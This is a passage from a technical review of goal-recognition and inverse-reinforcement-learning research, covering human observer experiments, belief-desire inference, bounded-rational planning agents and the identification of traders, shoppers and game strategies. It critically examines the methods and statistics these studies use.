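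The two-goal grid shows how much the resemblance matters. Suppose an observer has seen seven earlier walks to B, as many as GRAIL had for each goal, and all seven began with a step up. The probability that a B-bound agent goes right when it could also go up is $h$, and before seeing these walks the observer thought every value of $h$ equally likely. After counting only the first move of each walk, the observer expects $h$ to be about 1/9. When a new walk starts with a step right, the probability of A is 0.90, and after three steps right it is 0.994. Without the earlier walks, these probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.80.

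The extra confidence is justified if the same person is walking again. But if the walker is someone else, who always goes right first wherever they are heading, those three steps are no evidence of the goal. The observer is then almost certain of A for no good reason, and would have been better off without seeing the seven walks.

The experiments rarely test recognisers on agents whose habits differ from those in the training data. In GRAIL's experiments, the demonstrations and the test trajectories came from the same simulated agents, with the same habits or the same kind of noise. Shamir and Mirsky used different learning algorithms for the examples and the test agents in the continuous environments. Gaurav and Ziebart moved the balls between training and testing, and had 18 people steer the arm in the tests. Neither of these two experiments deliberately used test agents whose habits contradicted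 those in the training data.

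## Experiments with human observers and with agents that hold false beliefs

A recogniser trained on one person's habits can badly misjudge another person's goals, yet people readily guess strangers' goals from a few seconds of movement. In 2009, Baker and colleagues measured such guesses in three experiments and compared them with the predictions of several models.

### Three maze experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Goals A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, while C's position varied from maze to maze. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, for example after 3, 7 or 11 steps, and left the path so far on the screen. Participants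 then picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it on a nine-point scale. To compare the ratings with a model's probabilities, Baker and colleagues rescaled them to add up to 1 for each of the 99 animations.

All the models assume noisily rational choice, but they differ in the goals an agent can have:

- In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there, so any detour is a mistake.
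- In the changing-goal model, there is some probability after each step that the agent picks its goal afresh.
- In the subgoal model, the agent may want to pass through some other square on the way.
- In the motion heuristic, only the latest step counts. This is the changing-goal model with a new goal picked after every step.

After three steps right on the two-goal grid, the probability that the agent's goal is A is 0.89 if the goal is fixed. If the agent chooses its goal again with probability 0.25 after each step, this falls to 0.82, because it may have taken the early steps toward a goal it has since abandoned. The heuristic gives 0.67 regardless of how many steps right came before.

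In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths by the same alien to a single visible goal. They then rated whether it would take a direct path from a new starting point or one through an intermediate square. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings, with parameters fitted to one part of the data and tested on the rest.

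| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal and subgoal models were bound to do badly in the second experiment because they assign one goal to the whole path and so give the same answer at every marked point. In the third experiment, people expected the alien to return to an intermediate square if its earlier paths had detoured through it, especially if the detours were long. They didn't expect this when an obstacle explained the bend. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct path, and the changing-goal model treats each bend as a passing change of goal that is little help in predicting the next trip.

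In the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the best model, because in most of the animations the latest step and the whole path suggest the same goal. Mazes with a gap in the wall distinguish the models better. An alien heading for B would save steps by going through the gap, so one that goes round instead is probably not heading for B. After ten steps, when the latest moves were equally consistent with A and B, people who had seen the alien go round rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability. If the alien then stepped towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A at that point, and only the changing-goal model matched people's judgements both before and after the step.

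### Matching people and being right

These correlations measure agreement with human judgements, which can be wrong. Baker and colleagues made each path by choosing a goal and then choosing whether the alien went round the wall or through the gap, so some aliens heading for B took the long way round. After seven steps, participants reasonably gave B a low rating, although B had been the goal from the start. The changing-goal model scored well by making the same mistake, and it then inferred that the alien had changed its goal.

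A model can also predict people's ratings well but explain the paths badly. When Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model makes the paths in the first experiment, the heuristic came last, slightly behind the fixed-goal model, although it was second-best at predicting the ratings. In each of the three experiments, however, the model that best explained the paths also best predicted the ratings. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer which kind of goal explains the behaviour they see, as well as which particular goal.

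The experiments give little guidance on how reliable an observer should assume a new agent to be. The best-fitting $\beta$ for the changing-goal model was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, and the subgoal model fitted best with 5 in the third. Unlike an observer in the street, participants also knew that the dot was an agent with a goal, and in the first two experiments they knew all the candidate goals. The results do support the claim that people's average judgements in simple mazes roughly follow Bayes' rule combined with a planner, and that they take into account routes the agent could have taken but didn't.

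### Agents that don't know where things are

The maze models assume that the agent knows the layout. Suppose an observer of the two-goal grid thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent wrongly believes the square to its right is blocked. An agent heading for A goes up first only if it holds that false belief. An agent heading for B always goes up first if it holds the false belief and does so half the time otherwise, which gives a probability of 0.6. After one step up, the probability of A is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 1/4. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would have ruled A out. The probability that the agent holds the false belief rises from 20% to 50%. If the agent then takes two steps right without changing its mind about the obstacle, the probability of A rises to 0.57, making A the more likely goal.

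In 2011, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, extended planner-based recognition to agents with incomplete information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly. It acts on a belief state $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s) \propto P(o \mid s, a) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a)\, b(s')$$

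In their example, an agent searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. The prior probabilities of these goals are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent believes that A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. It believes that B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When the agent looks in the right drawer, it overlooks the item one time in five.

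The observer sees the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This sequence makes sense given the beliefs of an agent that wants A. After finding nothing in drawer 1, the agent gives that drawer a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 against 0.4 for drawer 2, so it tries drawer 2. If it finds nothing there, the weights are 0.12 and 0.08, which are the original odds of 60 to 40, so drawer 1 is again the best place to look. An agent that wanted B and always tried the most likely drawer would open 2, 3 and 2 before trying 1.

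Ramírez and Geffner's program gives probabilities of 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. The three observed actions are only about 1.7 times as likely under A as under B, probably because the observer may have missed some actions. Any longer search that includes these three openings in the same order also fits the observations, and an unlucky or careless agent looking for B could carry out such a search.

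For each candidate goal, the program uses a POMDP planner to compute the expected cost of reaching the goal from each belief state. It then simulates many agents, which are more likely to choose actions with lower expected costs. It randomly samples what each simulated agent sees, because the observer doesn't know what the real agent saw. The likelihood of the observed actions under a goal is the share of simulated agents that performed them in the observed order, whatever else they did in between. The program then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each goal from these likelihoods.

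This needs many simulated agents. If only one agent in 5,000 would produce the observed sequence, 1,000 simulations will miss it about 82% of the time, in which case the goal gets a probability of zero. Ramírez and Geffner used 10,000 simulations per goal in their main tests. The table gives the share of tests in which the true goal was rated most likely, with the average number of observed actions in brackets.

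| Problem | Candidate goals | 30% of actions | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (printing, coffee or both) | 3 | 1.00 (4.9) | 1.00 (7.6) | 1.00 (10.8) |
| Kitchen (five dishes) | 5 | 0.73 (3.8) | 0.85 (5.8) | 0.95 (8.3) |
| Drawers | 3 | 0.77 (2.9) | 0.80 (3.9) | 0.93 (6.0) |

Three or four actions were enough to identify the goal about three times in four, far better than guessing. As in the planning benchmarks, though, the actions came from anywhere in the search, including its end. There were also only ten tests per goal at each level, so the rise from 0.77 to 0.80 in the drawers problem is a difference of one test.

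In Ramírez and Geffner's setup, the observer doesn't know what the agent has seen, but knows what the agent believed at the start and how those beliefs change. The simulated agents and the observed ones also used the same planner's cost estimates. Ramírez and Geffner describe how to handle unknown starting beliefs by listing several possibilities with a probability for each and inferring the belief and the goal together. They didn't test this, and they leave agents whose model of the world differs from the observer's as an open problem.

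### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people infer beliefs and desires jointly. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck parked nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

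People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. His favourite truck is nowhere in the scene, so a method that considers only the visible goals can't reach this conclusion. The model of Baker and colleagues can, because its candidates are combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For a single action $A$ it computes

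$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

where $S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the agent sees in it, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the agent's beliefs before and after looking, $B$ stands for both beliefs, and $D$ is how much it wants each truck. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the agent can see from where it stands, how seeing it changes the agent's beliefs, and how the agent acts on beliefs and desires. The full model repeats this for every step.

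As with the walker who avoids the icy path, the student's walk doesn't determine his belief and his desire separately. He may think the Mexican truck is probably there, or he may want it so much that even a small chance of finding it is worth the walk. The model resolves this ambiguity with a prior that spreads probability roughly evenly over a range of beliefs and desires.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the agent's desires and starting beliefs in 73 scenes of this kind. In the second, 176 people judged the locations of three food carts that only the agent could see. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scene, the agent looks north, walks far enough to see west, and returns north without checking east. It can't have seen an open cart A in the north, or it would have stayed there. It stopped searching after looking west,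 so cart A must be there and closed, which puts B in the north and C in the east. People overwhelmingly gave this answer, and so did the model.

The next table compares the full model with two simplified versions and with a set of motion cues, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Starting beliefs | Hidden carts |
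|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also makes the model worse at explaining desires. An observer who assumes that the student knew about the Lebanese truck can't explain why he walked round the building and back. The motion cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but they needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

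The 0.91 correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). They had also excluded five scenes in which no rational agent would have behaved as shown, where an assumption of rationality would have been most likely to fail.

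They warn that people may assume others are rational in areas of life where those others aren't. A model that copies human observers would then make the same error. They expect the assumption to be safest for movement through space towards things like food, which is the kind of behaviour these experiments tested.

POMDP planning takes a lot of computation, and later models often simplify it. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a joint inference of goals and beliefs in which the agent plans from a single state that it believes to be the true one. This takes much less computation, but the modelled agent acts as if it were certain. It would go round the building because it believed the Mexican truck was there, but never just to check whether it was.

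### Agents that plan only a little way ahead

An agent that knows everything relevant can still fail because it didn't think far enough ahead. Suppose someone wants a gem behind two locked doors but has only one key, which works only once. They use it on the first door and get stuck at the second. A human observer can still tell which gem they wanted. Methods that compare the effort needed to reach each goal have trouble because this gem is now impossible to reach.

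In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) handle such cases by modelling errors in planning instead of errors in individual actions. Their agent searches a limited number of states, follows the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The limit varies randomly around an average of 38 states. The search favours states that look close to the goal by a rough measure, such as distance ignoring doors, so even a sensible agent can waste a key.

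Their recognition method, sequential inverse plan search, runs many such agents alongside the real one:

1. The program creates a set of simulated agents for each candidate goal, typically ten, and all start with equal weight.
2. Each simulated agent makes a partial plan towards its goal.
3. When a new observation arrives, the program multiplies each simulated agent's weight by the probability of that observation if the real agent were following the same plan. With the settings in the experiments, being one square off on a grid cuts the weight by a factor of about 3,000.
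4. A simulated agent plans further only when its plan runs out or it lands in a state that the plan didn't cover.
5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by the agents pursuing it.

If a few agents hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops the rest. It can then try changes, such as giving an agent a different goal close to the latest observed state, or a new plan from the point where its path diverged from the real one. These changes bring back goals the program dropped too soon.

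The comparison method, Bayesian IRL, computes a noisily rational policy for every goal in advance and applies Bayes' rule to the observed actions. In one test, the agent took a key, opened a door, and then turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. Sequential inverse plan search rated the yellow gem as more likely at first and switched to blue when the agent turned back. Bayesian IRL kept giving yellow a high probability, because an agent that makes random action errors may well undo what it has just done. In the test with the wasted key, sequential inverse plan search inferred the right gem just before the agent used the key. Bayesian IRL inferred a nearer gem, and its answer stopped changing once no gem was reachable.

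In a pilot study, a few people (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement) judged ten paths, six of them flawed. Their average judgements correlated more strongly with sequential inverse plan search (0.89) than with Bayesian IRL (0.51).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy after each quarter of the trajectory. The next table shows their results for agents with limited planning. Each cell gives the share of tests in which the true goal ranked first, with its average probability in brackets. "Informed" Bayesian IRL had access to the test trajectories in advance, which a real observer would not have. "Plan comparison" is a variant of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method. It compares the shortest plan continuing from the observed actions with the shortest plan overall.

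| Problem and method | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxi, 3 goals** | | | |
| Inverse plan search | 0.46 (0.43) | 0.50 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.62) |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.33 (0.34) | 0.42 (0.33) | 0.92 (0.79) |
| Informed Bayesian IRL | 0.38 (0.35) | 0.46 (0.48) | 0.79 (0.81) |
| Plan comparison | 0.33 (0.33) | 1.00 (0.35) | 1.00 (0.53) |
| **Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals** | | | |
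| Inverse plan search | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.75 (0.51) | 0.70 (0.54) |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| Informed Bayesian IRL | 0.40 (0.34) | 0.55 (0.36) | 0.75 (0.43) |
| Plan comparison | 0.90 (0.35) | 0.70 (0.38) | 0.83 (0.64) |
| **Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals** | | | |
| Inverse plan search | 0.80 (0.52) | 0.90 (0.89) | 0.97 (0.96) |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.37 (0.19) | 0.47 (0.19) | 0.53 (0.19) |
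| Informed Bayesian IRL | 0.73 (0.19) | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.93 (0.45) |
| Plan comparison | 1.00 (0.36) | 1.00 (0.77) | 1.00 (0.91) |
| **Attacks on servers, 20 goals** | | | |
| Inverse plan search | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Informed Bayesian IRL | 0.92 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.52) |
| Plan comparison | 1.00 (0.42) | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.00 (1.00) |

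Inverse plan search clearly beats ordinary Bayesian IRL, except late in the taxi problem. But ordinary Bayesian IRL failed mainly because the other problems have too many states for it to compute usable policies, so these figures are weak evidence about which model of error is right. Plan comparison usually ranks the true goal first more often than inverse plan search does, even though the agents here plan badly. It is slower, though, taking about 330 seconds per step in the server problem, compared with 27 for inverse plan search. Most of the problems don't allow irreversible failures, so these results hardly test the case for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed inverse plan search.

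The server problem also shows a danger of using few simulated agents. After half the trajectory, the success rate and the average probability of the true goal are both 0.80, and the probabilities vary between tests as much as they would if each were either 0 or 1. So the program was apparently certain of a wrong goal in about a fifth of the tests. For these runs, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had switched off the step that brings back dropped goals.

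The method worked fairly well on real people, even though the observer didn't know how they planned. Five people produced 30 trajectories each, and after three quarters of a trajectory the method ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems. A wrong assumption about what looks promising to the agent can reduce accuracy more. In the word problems, accuracy was 77% when the observer and the simulated agents used the same rough measure of distance to the goal, but 33% when the observer assumed a cruder measure that counts only the unfinished parts of the goal.

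One remedy is to watch the agent in an environment that exposes how it plans. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments where behaviour is expected to reveal the most about how an agent thinks. This resembles goal recognition design, except that the observer is trying to infer how the agent plans instead of what its goal is.

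### Mistaken goals, missing goals and single actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, model two kinds of mistake besides poor planning. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or may do something it didn't intend, like pressing the wrong button. Allowing for more mistakes makes each step weaker evidence of the agent's goal, as a low $\beta$ does.

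*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) examined which information people use to infer goals. Whether a goal was achievable affected their judgements before they had seen any actions but made little difference afterwards, when they relied mainly on the actions and secondarily on their timing. This gives some support for keeping unreachable goals among the candidates, as inverse plan search does. A Bayesian model that plans as the actions arrive explained the judgements well.

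Most of these studies fitted at least one parameter to people's ratings, but *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) fixed every parameter in advance and used the same values in all four experiments. Its model infers an observed agent's goal and beliefs by inverse plan search. It treats a hypothesis as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95 and ignores any hypothesis below 0.1. These cut-offs save computation but can mislead the observer. On the two-goal grid, four steps to the right reduce the probability of B to 0.06, so an observer using this rule would ignore B, even though one in 16 agents heading for B starts with those four steps.

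The candidate list is a harder problem, because the methods so far can only choose among the goals on it. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer proposes goals from what it sees and then tests them by inverse planning. For example, if an agent spelling a word with blocks has placed the letter I on top of N, the observer may propose "pink". The observer no longer needs a complete list, but it can still overlook the right word, since "sink" and "wink" also fit those two blocks.

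*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) used the shortest observations in this group. Its 60 participants saw an agent take one action on an arrangement of coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it wanted. In other trials they predicted the agent's actions. A model that takes account of the agent's body correlated at 0.88 with the judgements in both tasks, higher than a standard robot planner or simple heuristics.

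## Recorded behaviour of traders, shoppers and players in a combat game

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the agent a goal and checked whether the observer could infer it. Records of real behaviour seldom include the goal. A futures exchange, for example, records every order a trader places but not what the trader was trying to achieve. Researchers using these records therefore test whether an observer can recognise something the researchers do know, such as which trader placed the orders or whether a shopper is a man or a woman.

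### Ten traders in the E-Mini market

Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, studied four weeks of trading in the E-Mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose price follows an index of American shares. Their data include every order, change and cancellation, and the account behind each. They picked the ten accounts with the highest trading volume out of about 10,000. They took four two-hour windows of each account's activity per day for 20 days, giving 80 windows per account.

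Yang and colleagues described each moment by five variables. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the best, second-best, third-best and fifth-best prices, and the last is the trader's own holding. Each variable can be low, normal or high, which gives $3^5 = 243$ states. The trader's actions are to place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or to buy or sell immediately at the market price.

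They inferred a reward function for each window in two ways, with a linear method based on Ng and Russell's and with GPIRL, which infers a separate reward for each action in each state. For every pair of traders, they trained a standard classifier on 60 randomly chosen windows per trader and tested it on the remaining 20.

| | Linear IRL | GPIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over 45 pairs | 60.4% | 96.5% |
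| Least accurate pair | 42.5% | 80.0% |
| Most accurate pair | 80.0% | 100% |
| Numbers describing each window | 243 | 7,290 |

Guessing would be right half the time, and the linear method did worse than that for seven pairs. (The paper's conclusion gives GPIRL's advantage as 6%, which doesn't match its tables.) Telling two traders apart is easier than picking one out of ten. If GPIRL's errors were independent, it would choose the true trader in all nine comparisons with the others only about 73% of the time.

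### Unseen states and missing actions

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to incomplete observation. In two hours, a trader encounters only some of the 243 states. Each of the five variables counts as normal when it is within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If the variables were independent and Gaussian, all five would be normal 77% of the time, leaving 23% for the other 242 states.

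The linear method requires the trader's action in every state and assumes there is only one per state, but real traders vary their actions. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the trader took seven different actions in the same state, the most common only 26% of the time. GPIRL allows for several preferred actions in a state and fills in unobserved states from similar ones.

Results from a simulated market give this explanation some support. In Yang's *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, a linear method distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy. The simulation could run until the observer had seen the traders' complete policies. But the task was also different, and recognising high-frequency trading is probably easier than distinguishing two of the busiest accounts in a real market.

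The two methods also differ in how they assign rewards. The linear method gives each state one reward, while GPIRL is described as giving each state 30, although the paper's definition of the actions allows for only 22. Suppose two traders face the same balanced market, and one keeps placing orders at the best price while the other keeps cancelling orders further away. GPIRL can represent this difference by giving the two actions different rewards. The linear method can represent it only if the actions lead to different states, because Ng and Russell's condition compares actions by the states they lead to. In a market that trades about three million contracts a day, one order changes very little, so a wide range of the linear method's reward functions would fit either trader, even with longer observation.

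As on Qiao and Beling's grid, a comparison with plain counts of each trader's actions in each state would have shown how much the inferred rewards add beyond those counts.

### Windows that share an hour

GPIRL's score may also be too high because of how Yang and colleagues divided the data. The two morning windows overlap by an hour, and so do the two afternoon windows. When 60 of a trader's 80 windows go into the training set at random, 76% of the test windows share an hour with a training window, and about 99% have a training window from the same day. The classifier can therefore score well by recognising an hour of trading it has already seen, a problem known as leakage.

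The paper describes averaging results over 100 random splits, but the published figures don't quite fit that procedure. Every figure for the linear method is a multiple of 1/160, and each pair of traders has 160 windows, so Yang and colleagues may instead have tested each window once. That would not prevent leakage unless they also avoided splitting overlapping windows between the training and test data.

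Leakage can't explain the whole difference between the methods, because the linear method used the same overlapping windows and scored only 60%. But GPIRL probably gained more from the overlap, because its 7,290 numbers can capture far more detail about a particular hour than the linear method's 243.

Leakage can greatly inflate accuracy. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured its effect in brain recordings cut into half-overlapping windows. With a random split, a classifier detected attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder with 95.6% accuracy and Parkinson's disease with 92.0%, averaging the accuracy for patients and healthy people. When all of a person's windows were in either the training set or the test set, accuracy fell to 61.0% and 56.2%. Removing leakage might lower the trader result by less, because a trader has to appear in both sets, whereas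 Aggul's classifier had to recognise a disease in new people.

Studies that identify individuals are a closer comparison. *Improving the workflow to crack Small, Unbalanced, Noisy, but Genuine (SUNG) datasets* reports that, in recognising individual bonobos by their calls, keeping calls from the same sequence together lowered one classifier's accuracy by 12.5 points. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) cites an experiment that identified people from their movements with 89% to 95% accuracy with no delay, but only 42% a week later. Another study it cites found no effect from delays of hours or days.

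The fairest test for the traders would be to train on the first three weeks and test on the fourth. Yang and colleagues report no test on days left out of training, so their result doesn't show how well GPIRL would recognise a trader in a later week.

### Identity as a substitute for goals

Even if GPIRL passed that test, the result would show only that it can recognise traders. Nobody outside the trading firms knows what these ten accounts were trying to achieve, so the account number is used as the label in place of the goal. If a trader spent Monday building up a holding and Tuesday selling it off, the label would stay the same even though the goal had changed. A recogniser that detected the change and classified the two days differently would score lower, as would one that grouped two traders with the same goal.

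An observer can tell chess players apart by their moves, even though nearly all of them presumably want to win. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to identify online players. From 100 games with the opening moves removed, the network picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time. A much simpler program that used only five opening moves was right 93% of the time, because players tend to memorise a few openings and repeat them.

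An observer who identifies people by their behaviour can also mistake one person for two. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided a player's games as White according to which of two first moves the player had used, the halves were on average as different from each other as from other players' games. The moves that best identify a player also need not be those that serve the player's goal. According to *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), accuracy in identifying players among a group of 400 rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, when the observer used only serious mistakes. Identification also depended on having many games, and accuracy was 11% with only ten games and no early moves. A trader's orders could likewise reveal a favourite price range or a habit of cancelling early without revealing what the trader wants.

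Yang and colleagues also tried to group the traders by type, though they acknowledge that they "do not have true labels". They compared the groups with their own reading of each account's trading volume and end-of-day holdings. GPIRL's rewards separated the three accounts they had judged to be different, while the linear method's rewards separated only two. In a second set of ten accounts, the two methods gave the same groups. Some agreement with a judgement based partly on holdings is to be expected, because the trader's holding is one of the model's five variables.

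Later work on markets has the same difficulty. *Liquidity takers behavior representation through a contrastive learning approach* (2023) covers 30 members of a French futures market over 300 days, and again treats two pieces of behaviour as similar if they come from the same member. Other studies avoid the problem by using simulated traders. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) uses investors of 15 known types, and *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) uses traders with known reward functions. Researchers can then check whether a method finds the right answer, but not whether real traders resemble the simulated ones.

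### Shoppers' gender and field of study

Hayes, Bao and colleagues (2011) studied shoppers in *Use of Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identity Prediction*, with groups of people as labels instead of individuals. They asked people to buy gifts on Walmart's website. Each person did four five-minute trials, each with a description of the recipient and a $100 budget. The researchers sorted the site's pages into ten types, such as department pages, item lists and the checkout page, and recorded the order in which people opened them.

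They assumed that each further page of the same type is worth less to the shopper. The reward for opening a page of type $a$ is

$$R(s,a) = w_a\,\big(M - (s_a + 1)\big)$$

where $s_a$ is the number of pages of that type already seen, $M$ is the most the shopper would want to see, and $w_a$ is the weight to infer. For example, suppose $M = 10$ and a shopper has a weight of 0.6 for item lists and 0.4 for department pages. The first three lists are worth 5.4, 4.8 and 4.2, and the first department page is worth 3.6, so the shopper opens three lists before considering a department page.

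The program tried about ten million sets of ten weights, covering every set that adds up to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each set, it worked out the ideal sequence of pages and compared the reward accumulated after each page with that of the recorded sequence. It kept the closest match, or the most central one if several tied. The chosen weights may partly describe the website, because the model lets a shopper go from any type of page to any other, while on a real site people often have to go through a list to reach an item.

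Hayes and colleagues then scored each trial by how much more common its weights were in one group than in another. They identified gender correctly 67.6% of the time and field of study (arts and sciences, engineering, or commerce) 66.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues don't give the number of participants or the group sizes. If the groups were equally large, guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and 33% for field. But if two thirds of the participants were men, an observer who always answered "man" would do almost as well as the method. Hayes and colleagues also report 86.2% accuracy at distinguishing commerce students from everyone else. If one participant in seven studied commerce, an observer who never answered "commerce" would score 86%.

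Another of their measures, which doesn't depend on group sizes, is the probability that a randomly chosen trial from one group scores higher than one from the other. It would be 0.5 if the scores were useless. The probability was 0.745 for gender and between 0.716 and 0.810 for the fields of study.

Hayes and colleagues apparently calculated the scores and chose the cut-offs using the same trials that they then classified, so the result may be less informative than it looks. They report no test on held-out cases. With ten weights and about eight ranges of values for each, the scoring has around 80 adjustable numbers, enough to fit many accidental differences between the groups. A fair test would hold out all the trials from some people, because if trials were held out at random, the same person's other trials could still be in the training set. Hayes and colleagues call the analysis exploratory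 and leave open whether one person's reward function stays the same from trial to trial.

Their experiment could have tested goal recognition directly, because they chose the gift recipients. An observer could have tried to infer from the first minute of browsing who the gift was for. But the ten page types would probably have been little help, because they don't show which products the person looked at.

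In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn shoppers' reasons by asking them. Their browser extension recorded 51 people's normal shopping on Amazon and occasionally prompted them to explain what they had just done. They collected 604 explanations across 28,904 actions, about one for every 48. People may not know or admit their real reasons, and an explanation such as wanting a subscription discount covers only one click. Still, such an explanation is better evidence of what the shopper wants than their gender or field of study.

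### Strategies in a combat game

Rucker and colleagues assigned the strategies in their combat game, so the true strategy is known. They simulated 36 matches between a red force of 12 computer-controlled players and a blue force of 11. Red always assaulted, while blue assaulted in 12 matches, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. A program recorded every player's position and health every three seconds.

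They summarised each match by a kernel expectation, a version of the feature expectation that averages similarities between situations instead of features. They described each recorded moment by the nearest and farthest living players on each side and by the angles of fire between the forces. A function $k$ then compares two moments and gives a number near 1 if they are alike and near 0 if they are not. For any situation $s$, the summary is

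$$\hat\mu(s) = \frac{20}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k(s_i, s)$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the recorded moments. If a quarter of them are just like $s$ and the rest are nothing like it, the value is 5. The factor of 20 is an arbitrary choice and is the same for every match.

Rucker and colleagues inferred a reward function from this summary with a version of Abbeel and Ng's projection method. They then trained a classifier on 35 matches, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every match. It identified 61% of the strategies from the summaries and 72% from the rewards. A classifier that always answered "flank" would be right 36% of the time.

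Those scores are 22 and 26 correct answers out of 36 matches. Even if the rewards corrected four of the summary's mistakes and introduced no new ones, a difference of at least four would occur by chance one time in eight. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rewards work better, though both descriptions clearly contain information about the strategy.

The simple summary trails by much less here than it did on Qiao and Beling's grid. Longer records probably help. The matches lasted between 54 and 468 seconds, so each provides roughly 18 to 156 recorded moments instead of six. The recording also covers the whole match, so no later behaviour is missing from the summary. An assault or a retreat changes the distance between the forces for much of the match, so the average distance can reveal the strategy without predicting what happens next.

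But the methods also differ. GPIRL uses the agent's action in each state, while Rucker and colleagues' rewards come from the summary and a simulation in which the other players repeat their recorded moves. As with the projection method on the grid, these rewards can't contain much information that isn't in the summary. Rucker and colleagues didn't test whether the summary would fall further behind on shortened records, which matters because a commander who wants to counter a strategy would need to recognise it well before the match ends.

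The hardest matches to identify were those in which the forces started close together. When Rucker and colleagues sorted the reward functions into three clusters, one contained 9 of the 11 fallback matches and another contained 20 of the 25 assault and flank matches. The third contained the other seven matches, a mixture of all three strategies. These were the only matches that began at very close range. The classifier made ten mistakes using rewards, at least four of them in these seven matches.

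Players in close-range matches often died quickly, which left less behaviour to observe. The survivors also had little time to carry out the strategy Rucker and colleagues assigned them. If a force told to flank loses most of its players before it can move to the side, its behaviour contains almost no evidence of flanking, so a better recogniser would not help.

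## Tests of language models as observers

When behaviour gives little evidence of a goal, an observer can still use knowledge of what people usually want in that setting. Language models have learned a lot about this from text, so they may be able to recognise goals from very few steps.

### Zero-shot recognition on the planning benchmark

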